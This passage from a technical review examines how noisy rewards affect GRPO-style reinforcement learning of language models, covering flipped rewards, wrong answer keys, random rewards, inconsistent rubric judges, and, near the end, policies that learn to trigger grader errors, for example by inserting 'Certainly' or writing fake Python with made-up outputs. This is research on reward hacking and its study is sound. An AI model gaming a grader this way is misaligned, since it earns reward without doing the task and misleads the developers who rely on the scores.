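*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra compute, spent on more rollouts per prompt, makes up for noise. The accuracy gap persisted, with sharply diminishing returns. A larger group of rollouts gives a more precise estimate of the average advantage, but it leaves J and $\sigma$ unchanged, so it doesn't have the same effect as more updates. The result is therefore evidence against relying on larger groups to overcome noise, but it doesn't refute the model.

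### Flipping whole groups

The best-known evidence of noise tolerance comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, in which Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They swapped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so right answers got 0 and wrong ones got 1. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. With half the questions flipped, training failed, as expected when J is zero.

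In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignored the answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, then declined because the policy reasoned until it ran out of space. Most of the climb from 5% therefore didn't require any information about which answers were right, so it can't show how well the policy learns from that information when grades are noisy.

Lv and colleagues flipped the grades of all the responses to a question together. They argue that flipping the grades of individual responses would hardly count as noise, since it only makes the rewards sparser. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two kinds of flipping and found the reverse. They trained two models with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems, each with three tests, and flipped 10% of the outcomes in four ways. The table shows the final score on 90 other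 problems. The score is essentially the average share of tests passed, with a penalty for responses that contain no code block.

| What flips together | Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a prompt | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results, across all responses | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one response | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.852 | 0.864 |

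Many of these settings ran only once or twice, so small differences mean little. But the way GRPO calculates advantages gives a good reason for the pattern. Swapping every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $(1-2e)A$, or 80% of its normal size when $e$ is 10%. A group of 16 wrong responses still has zero advantages after a swap, because its rewards are still all equal. If each reward instead flips independently with a 10% probability, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 wrong responses gets credit, and the whole update for that prompt then rewards a mistake.

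Real checkers can make either kind of error. A parser that can't read a particular reference answer fails on the whole group, while a judge with unstable verdicts misgrades individual responses. Results from whole-group flips probably understate the harm of misgrading individual responses.

Plesner and colleagues also varied the rate of whole-group flips, with three to six runs per setting for Qwen3-8B. The average score over two late evaluations was less than 1 point lower than without noise at rates up to 20%, and 2.0 points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the title claims more than the data can support. The policy's best score fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%.

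Even at 50% noise, the best score was 0.599, well above the untrained model's 0.487. The noise didn't affect the penalty for missing code blocks, so the policy could still learn to finish its answer in the right format. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that nothing improves when J is zero.

Gupta and Joshi cite this paper for the advice to prioritize precision, that is, to avoid false positives. The paper's current version withdraws the basis for that advice. In the experiment behind it, one random draw per group decided whether all passes became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every reward in the group became equal and the model learned nothing from that group. Exchanging the two error rates therefore does not change the distribution of advantages, so the experiment cannot show which error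 is worse.

### When a KL penalty holds the policy back

Rad, Lv and Plesner's teams all trained without a KL penalty. With one, random noise does change where training ends. The reward pulls the policy towards right answers, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, and a weaker reward signal loses more of this tug-of-war. Rad and colleagues derive such a balance point themselves. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that noise always makes it worse. In their model, training settles where

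$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \log\frac{c_0}{1-c_0} + \frac{J}{\beta\sigma}$$

Here $c_0$ is the reference model's accuracy on the prompt, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

The size of the loss, which the proof doesn't establish, depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the reference model is right 10% of the time and the noisy grader again has a J of 0.6. With a strong penalty of $\beta = 1$, accuracy settles at 45% with a perfect grader and 27% with the noisy one. With a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, both end above 99.9%. A weak penalty therefore can't explain a large loss by itself, at least in this idealized model.

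El Mansouri and colleagues nevertheless found large drops in accuracy when they flipped individual rewards. They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows some of their GSM8K results as percentages correct.

| Model | False-positive and false-negative rates | Perfect grader | Noisy grader | Noisy grader, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10%, 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
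| Qwen3-0.6B | 30%, 40% | 74.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10%, 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30%, 40% | 65.7 | 50.2 | 54.7 |

Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the loss to the training set-up, which used a fixed number of epochs and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

### Correcting for known error rates

The last column uses a correction from research on mislabelled data. If the error rates are known, each reward $r$ is replaced by $(r - F)/J$. For the grader that credits 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones, a reward of 1 becomes 1.17 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.5. A right response then earns 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0, as with a perfect grader.

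Ordinary GRPO undoes this correction because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation a perfect grader would produce.

Without the division, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, because $F$ disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. This restores the reward's strength against the KL penalty but amplifies the random variation just as much. The corrected Llama policy beat the one trained with a perfect grader, 71.0% to 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer, but the larger advantages may explain the result instead. A perfect-grader run with the same multiplier would test this.

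The gains were smaller with real reward models, at 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code with Dr. GRPO. To estimate the error rates, El Mansouri and colleagues took correct solutions and spoiled half of them by changing numbers or inserting bugs. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these deliberate errors, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

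Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a similar "backward" correction and also a "forward" one. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a developer can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small checking model. With artificial false negatives that depended on format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it improved on a rule-based reward by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

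### Wrong answers in the key

The random-flip experiments draw new errors each time a prompt comes up, but a wrong answer key makes the same error every time. This is worse because right responses to that question never get credit, so in the formula $T = 0$ and $J = -F$. J is then zero if the policy never gives the answer in the key and negative if it sometimes does. A dataset with 90% correct keys has a clearly positive J on average, but the policy still gets a useless or harmful signal on the 10% of questions with wrong keys.

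*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls a wrong label active if the policy ever produces it and inactive if the policy never does. Early in training, accuracy rose about equally on correctly labelled and mislabelled questions, and accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind only later. Presumably the policy first applies what it learns from the correct labels to all questions, an effect that Rad and colleagues' one-prompt model can't capture.

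In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied a particularly bad case, in which the wrong keys are the model's own mistakes. They used apparently wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as keys, removed those that turned out to be right, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. The loss averaged 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and grew steadily as that share increased.

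The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the right ones. The policy already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys, so it earned reward easily and had little incentive to explore better ones. The policy trained on the wrong keys did no better than one that Zhu and Kang rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. When they allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

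Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with half of the keys wrong, and none made up the loss. One of the five was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, supplied with the true noise rates. It assumes every question has the same error rates. Rescaling the reward can strengthen a weak signal, but it doesn't identify the questions with a negative J.

Using random numbers as answer keys did even more damage, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is odd, because the policy should rarely produce those numbers, so the labels should mostly be inactive. The rare matches may explain this, since a single lucky match in a group gets a very large advantage, however bad its reasoning.

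Real annotation errors had effects of similar size. Zhu and Kang corrected the mistakes in a sample of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones. These models are much larger than those in the random-flip experiments, so scale doesn't seem to protect a model from errors in the answer key.

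### Random rewards that raised scores

One result seems to contradict the theory. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of zero by construction. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The gains mostly did not carry over to Llama and OLMo 2 models, and they largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

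*Spurious Rewards* offers clipping as an explanation for why random rewards can raise scores. With a typical limit of 20%, a round of updates stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by a fifth of its starting value. A token that starts at 10% reaches the limit at 8% or 12%. A token that starts at 90% reaches the lower limit at 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, so clipping never stops its rise. Random pushes can therefore make common choices more common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, and if this habit produces right answers, strengthening it raises the score.

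*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore just make the model more likely to recall what it has memorized.

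The remaining explanation is that a strong model can already solve many of the problems, and almost any training that gets it to use a productive style consistently will reveal this latent ability. Lv and colleagues' reward for reasoning phrases fits this explanation well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything. It also reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of Qwen alone can't explain.

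Other evidence from 2026 suggests that random rewards are less powerful than they seemed, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Rad and colleagues' policy gained only 0.6 points on code when J was zero, and in Plesner and colleagues' runs the policy could still learn the format. Zhu and Kang found that the supposedly wrong labels in *Spurious Rewards* were often right, which undermines that paper's separate claim that wrong labels work nearly as well as correct ones. Their finding can't explain the gains from random rewards, which don't use labels.

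The gains disappear on AIME 2025, but that isn't decisive either. It is consistent with contamination, since the problems are newer than the model. However, they are also harder than those in MATH-500, so training would have less latent ability to bring out.

Whichever explanation is right, comparing a trained policy with the untrained model can greatly overstate what a grader contributes. On MATH-500, training with correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. A fair test of a noisy grader therefore needs one run with random rewards and one with format-only rewards. Gupta and Joshi also recommend benchmarks newer than the model, a check for memorized problems, several model families, and results for both the final and the best checkpoint.

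### Mostly Qwen, mostly mathematics

Few experiments meet this standard. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely have more than 32 billion parameters. Memorized maths answers are less of a concern in the code experiments, but Rad and colleagues used Qwen2.5, and most of Plesner and colleagues' repeated runs used Qwen3. Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions. Qwen3-8B's best score on GPQA Diamond was 60.0% with a perfect grader and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped, but they ran each setting only once.

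Results for other models conflict. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerates noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi reported that it collapsed when the grades for 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found nearly the reverse with different models. With a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 40%, Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6% on MATH, compared with 52.8% with a perfect grader, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. J was 0.3 for both models, so a grader's error rates aren't enough to predict how much a particular model will lose.

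## Noise in rubric scores: unstable verdicts and small differences

When every reward is 0 or 1, two error rates are enough to describe a grader with random errors, and Youden's J combines them into one number. A rubric score can take many values in between, so a group of rollouts can contain differences that are too small to mean anything. GRPO magnifies these differences. A judge that gives the same response different scores on different runs can create them even between equally good responses.

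### How a small difference becomes a large advantage

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, and eight rollouts answer the same prompt. Seven of them score 0.60 and one scores 0.65. The standard deviation is only about 0.017, so dividing each score's difference from the mean by it gives the top response an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. (Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get +2.47 and −0.35.) A group with one right answer and seven wrong ones would get exactly the same advantages, because the size of the gap cancels out. If the gap exists only because the judge misread one criterion, the entire update for this prompt rewards that mistake.

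This can't happen to the same degree with 0/1 rewards. In a group of eight that contains both rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that dividing by it therefore changes the relative size of the advantages by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. Li and colleagues trained models to recommend films, books and music, using suggestions from several Reddit users as references. If the reward is the share of users who named a title, a title that one of 40 users named can earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run with a different model and a control on list length trained normally, so Li and colleagues call the problem a worst case.

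Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive how much noise the division lets into the update. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the scores that one response would get from repeated grading, and let $V$ be the variance of the scores across a prompt's rollouts. With $G$ rollouts, the expected squared error of the update is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

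where $s$ is the direction in which a rollout pushes the weights. Since $V$ includes the noise, $\sigma^2/V$ is simply the share of the score variance that is noise, and it can't exceed 1.

Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the real differences between rollouts in a group have a standard deviation of 0.20, noise makes up 6% of the variance in their scores. If the real differences shrink to 0.05, noise makes up 50%, and at 0.01 it makes up 96%. GRPO rescales the scores to the same spread in all three cases, so an update that is almost pure noise changes the weights about as much as an informative one.

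One remedy is to leave out the division, so that small differences stay small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and diversity of responses when a reward model supplied finely graded scores. The change made little difference on maths problems with exact 0/1 rewards.

Another remedy is to skip prompts whose rollouts all score about the same. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Training only on the prompts with the highest reward variance raised the best success rate from 17% to 38%. Sokoban's rules determine its rewards exactly, but when a judge assigns the rewards, inconsistent verdicts also raise the variance, so the same filter could favour the prompts with the noisiest grades.

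### The chance of a reversed sign

Noise does the most damage when it changes the sign of an advantage, because training then makes a better-than-average response less likely. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. Let $S$ be the variance of the true quality differences divided by the variance of the noise. For a response whose true quality is $d$ standard deviations from the group's average, the chance of the right sign is

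$$\Phi\!\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{S}{1-1/G}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Zheng and colleagues evaluate this at $d = 1$, but many responses lie closer to the average than that. The table gives the chances for a group of eight.

| Signal-to-noise ratio $S$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 0.5$ | $d = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 86% | 70% |
| 1 | 86% | 70% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 65% | 57% |

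If the true differences are also normally distributed, about a quarter of all advantages have the wrong sign when $S$ is 1. Many of these reversals are minor, because responses near the average usually get small advantages. Zheng and colleagues still consider the formula a best case, because real judges make correlated errors that depend on things like response length.

### Real differences and inconsistent verdicts

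One round of grading can't show whether a difference in scores is real. Suppose a judge gives half of the responses credit on some criterion. Half of them may clearly meet it, or the criterion may be so vague that the judge effectively flips a coin for each response. Grading every response five times distinguishes the two cases. In the first, each response gets five identical verdicts, and in the second, most responses get a mixture.

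*RAR²* (2026), by a team at Tencent, turns this idea into a filter for rubric rewards. Let $v$ be a single verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let $q$ be the probability that the judge says yes to a particular response. The variance of the verdicts on one criterion then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The term $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ measures stable differences between responses, and $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$ measures the judge's inconsistency on the same response. If half of the responses always pass and the others always fail, $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is 0.25 and $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$ is 0. With the coin-flipping judge, these values are swapped.

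The share of the variance that comes from stable differences is called $\phi$. Averaging $K$ verdicts leaves the stable differences alone and divides the inconsistency by $K$, which raises the share to

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

| $\phi$ | One verdict | Four verdicts | Eight verdicts | Sixteen verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
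| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

For a criterion with a $\phi$ of 0.2, going from one verdict to four raises $\phi$ by 0.3, while going from eight to sixteen raises it by only 0.13. If a criterion is very unstable, even sixteen verdicts leave more noise than signal, and dropping it may be better.

The Tencent method collects five verdicts per criterion on each of 16 rollouts. A statistical model then estimates the probability that stable differences between rollouts account for at least half of the variance in the averaged verdicts, which with five verdicts requires a $\phi$ of at least 1/6. If this probability is below 55%, the method removes the criterion from the reward for the whole group, unless there is too little evidence against the criterion or its weight is very large. The disagreement filter of Liu and colleagues instead neutralizes individual rollouts on which two judges disagree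 and leaves the rubric unchanged.

### What dropping unstable criteria achieves

During training on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable, meaning that the judge gave conflicting verdicts on more than about a quarter of the responses. Better judges are steadier but not fully consistent. In a separate test, three judges each graded the same 100 answers to finance and law questions four times. The total score changed for 24% of the answers with GPT-6 Astra, 38% with Claude Opus 5 and 60% with DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

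The training experiments compared the method with plain rubric rewards on HealthBench, on finance and law questions from PRBench, and on tasks from five professions in $OneMillion-Bench. Both versions averaged five verdicts, so the gains come from the filter, not the extra grading. The table shows HealthBench scores and the average over all five test sets.

| Policy | HealthBench, plain | HealthBench, filtered | Average, plain | Average, filtered |
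|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 30.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.7% | 74.3% | 43.9% | 47.5% |

Removing criteria at random lowered the 4B model's HealthBench score to 43.1%, so a shorter rubric isn't better in itself. The filter's threshold also matters a lot. At 40%, the filter removed only 1.6% of the HealthBench criteria and the score was 46.7%. At 70%, it removed 25.8% and the score fell to 44.6%, lower than with no filter. A developer with a different judge or dataset might have to find the right threshold again.

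The same model, gpt-oss-120b, graded both the training and the test responses, so the policies could have learned to score well with that particular grader. A blind comparison by human experts is therefore more convincing. The experts preferred the filtered 4B policy's answer for 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the plain policy's for 9, with 19 ties. On PRBench, they preferred the filtered policy 79 to 18.

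*RAR²* also reports that its training signal agrees with experts more than 95% of the time, compared with 72% to 83% for plain rubric rewards on PRBench. The filter can't explain all of this difference. With gpt-oss-120b, the plain verdicts disagreed with the experts on 27.8% of the items, and the filter dropped only 15.1%. Even if every dropped item was a disagreement, disagreements on 12.7% of the items should have remained, but the paper reports 1.8%. The experts chose from different labels for the two methods, which may account for part of the gap.

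### Consistent scores can still depend on wording

Greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the most likely next token, gives steadier verdicts without repeated grading, but it hides the judge's uncertainty instead of removing it. In the Tencent experiments, the judge's agreement with experts was more than 15% lower with greedy decoding than with sampling and high reasoning effort.

A judge that gives the same score to exact repeats can still change its score when only the wording changes. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people and made 55 versions of each, with the same itinerary but different phrasing, order or formatting. Gemini 3 Flash at temperature zero gave identical scores to exact repeats, but when a plan discussed the same three travellers in a different order, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.5 on a ten-point scale. Across all three judges,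 rewording medium- and high-quality plans for eight people produced 2.6 times as much score variance as repeating them unchanged.

This exposes a weakness in filters that rely on repeated verdicts. Rollouts in a group are worded differently. If the judge consistently scores one phrasing higher, the difference looks stable, so $\phi$ is high and the criterion stays in the reward. Averaging more verdicts only estimates the judge's bias toward that phrasing more precisely. Testing for this bias requires rewording the response and grading it again.

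Part of the instability in the travel experiment came from how the judge weighted the travellers. Zheng and colleagues had Gemini rate how well a plan served each traveller and also set each traveller's weight. For groups of eight, rewording produced a score variance of 0.96. Using equal weights with the same ratings lowered the variance to 0.72. Implicit aggregation could have the same problem, because the judge also sets the weights there.

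### Do many criteria average out the noise?

A rubric score is an average, so one might expect the mistakes on individual criteria to cancel. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, formalize this argument. If each criterion has independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the noise in the total score has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

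With ten equally weighted criteria, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 10 and the variance falls to a tenth. If one criterion has ten times the weight of each of the others, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is only 3.3, because a mistake on the heavy criterion dominates the total.

Bhattarai and colleagues note that correlated errors do not average away. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$, the variance with $M$ equal weights is

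$$\tau^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}$$

With ten criteria and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.55 of its original value. A hundred criteria would bring it to 0.505, so adding more hardly helps.

Errors could correlate because of the halo effect, in which a good overall impression makes a grader lenient on every criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges grade one criterion at a time in its main experiments, although grading the whole rubric at once needs fewer calls.

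It is unclear how strong the halo effect is in language models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly essay scores on different traits correlate after accounting for the quality of the essay. The median correlations for model judges were 0.19 and 0.37 on two sets of essays, while those for trained human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. If the two medians were error correlations, averaging ten criteria would reduce the noise variance to 0.27 and 0.43 of a single criterion's. But the estimates depend heavily on the calibration. Under a different calibration, the correlations for the same human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.26, and the paper does not settle whether model judges or human raters have the stronger halo effect.

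The evidence for correlated errors between judges is clearer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classified 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

Averaging across criteria doesn't guarantee a better training signal, even when the errors are independent, because it also shrinks the real differences between responses. If ten criteria measure uncorrelated qualities, averaging them cuts the variance of both the errors and the real differences to a tenth. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the scores but leaves the ratio of signal to noise the same as for a single criterion. Adding criteria improves the ratio only if the real differences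 correlate more strongly across criteria than the errors do. Averaging repeated verdicts on the same criterion reduces the noise without shrinking the real differences.

Zheng and colleagues found that scoring more items did not always make grades more stable. They compared a single overall rating, a rubric with five fixed dimensions, and a checklist of yes-or-no questions that grew with the number of travellers. For groups of eight, rewording a plan caused a score variance of 1.57 with the overall rating, 0.82 with the rubric and 2.22 with the checklist, even though the checklist had the most items to average over. The checklist may also have spread good and bad plans further apart, which would make its higher variance less harmful. For groups of two, the overall rating varied least.

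### Weighting criteria by how well they discriminate

The weights in a rubric express how important each criterion is, but an important criterion may provide no training signal. If every rollout states the correct diagnosis, the criterion for it adds the same points to every score and cancels out of the advantages. Some methods therefore give more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. POW3R (2026), one such method, scored 47.7% on HealthBench with the 4B policy in the Tencent comparison, compared with 46.2% for plain rubric rewards and 49.7% for the stability filter. Noise also makes rollouts' scores differ, so weighting criteria by these differences alone can amplify unstable ones.

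Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model that testing organizations use for exam questions. Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, and a response of overall quality $z$ meets it with probability

$$\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

A high $a_j$ means that the chance of passing rises steeply with quality, so a verdict on that criterion gives a lot of information about quality. A small network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and criterion and keeps learning from new verdicts during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all of a response's verdicts, given a prior that discourages extreme estimates. Two responses with equal points can therefore get different rewards.

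Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with this method than with ordinary GRPO, averaged over four datasets. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gain could partly be due to chance differences between runs. Letting discrimination vary between criteria seems to matter little. Accuracy in predicting a missing verdict from the others was 79.5% when discrimination varied and 79.4% when it was the same for every criterion, on a scale where 50% is chance.

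The larger practical benefit may be that fewer criteria need judging. The model can be used to choose which criteria to judge next, and training with half of the criteria came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. However, the model assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality and that verdicts are independent once this quality is known. A halo effect breaks the independence assumption, and the model could then count errors shared by several criteria as evidence of quality.

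### Errors among the best responses

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring errors do the most harm among the best responses, because training concentrates on whatever scores highest. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the training reward, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier for a response with a reward of 1 is about 148 times the multiplier for one with a reward of 0.5.

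Zhang and colleagues rank the reference model's responses from 0 to 1, once by true quality and once by the grader's score. Let $g(x)$ be the true rank of the response that the grader puts at rank $x$. The trained policy's chance of beating the reference model is then a weighted average of the true ranks:

$$\int_0^1 w(x)\,g(x)\,dx, \qquad w(x)=\frac{e^{x/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

With a perfect grader and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 90%. If the grader reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, the figure falls only to 89.8%, but if it reverses the better half, the figure falls to 60%. Zhang and colleagues also find that a grader that ranks the top 10% correctly but misorders the rest gives nearly the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from the reference model.

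The argument assumes that the grader makes the same ranking mistakes every time, rather than random ones, and it describes the policy at the end of optimization. Early in training, when most rollouts are poor, the grader still needs to distinguish poor responses from mediocre ones.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics and then refine them by comparing two responses and adding criteria that tell them apart. In one case, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until the refined rubric also required the answer to say that urgent imaging was necessary, which only one of them did. The strongest version repeated the process on the top-scoring pair from a varied pool of responses. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B.

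| Rubric | Top-region accuracy | Low-region accuracy | Health win rate | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

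Accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the rubric and GPT-4.1 ranked the same response higher. Ties count as wrong, so accuracy below 50% doesn't mean the rubric was worse than guessing.

The two single-pair rubrics give the clearest test of the theory. The rubric from a good pair improved accuracy more among weak responses, while the rubric from a great pair improved it more among strong ones and trained the better policy. The most diverse rubric fits the theory less well, because it trained the best policy despite being slightly less accurate among strong responses than the rubric from four great pairs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, but HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, also support the overall result. They rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the most diverse ones.

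Random noise is also hardest to avoid among strong responses. As the policy improves, the real differences between its rollouts shrink, but the judge may be no more consistent than before. Noise then makes up a larger share of each advantage, just as training comes to depend on distinguishing excellent answers from very good ones.

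## When the policy can learn to trigger the grader's errors

Youden's J, measured before training, is a poor guide to errors that the policy can learn to trigger. Suppose the earlier grader, which credits any response containing "Certainly", grades all other responses correctly. If 2% of wrong answers contain the word at first, J is 0.98, almost the same as a perfect grader's. If the policy then learns to include the word in every response, J falls to zero and the grades no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

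### Arithmetic with a faulty grader

Egashira and colleagues measured how much such errors harm training, using sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one type of error at a time to an exact checker and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a version of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 500 new sums that each policy got right.

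| Grader's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Credits a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Credits wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
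| Credits any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Credits any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcomes delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, and final accuracy was fairly close to that with a perfect grader. Within 500 steps, the delay could still hurt accuracy considerably. OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader randomly rejected half of its right answers.

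Crediting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 100%. Almost every rollout then earned a reward of 1, so most advantages were zero and training no longer pushed the policy to become more precise. Qwen's plateau at 64% to 69% accuracy also makes its progress look better than it was. Sampling the untrained model less randomly was enough to raise its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%, so the further gain after training was modest.

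The two trigger words gave very different results, even though the grader treated them identically. The pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why one word was harmless and another was not

When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy began its response with that word and then did the sum as usual, mostly correctly. When the trigger was "python", it started writing Python-like code. It couldn't run the code, so it made up an output, in one example about −33 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. The grader rewarded only the word, but training reinforced the whole style of answer that came with it.

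Egashira and colleagues measure this association with the conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that response $y$ would get from a perfect grader. The conditional advantage is the average over $S_t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

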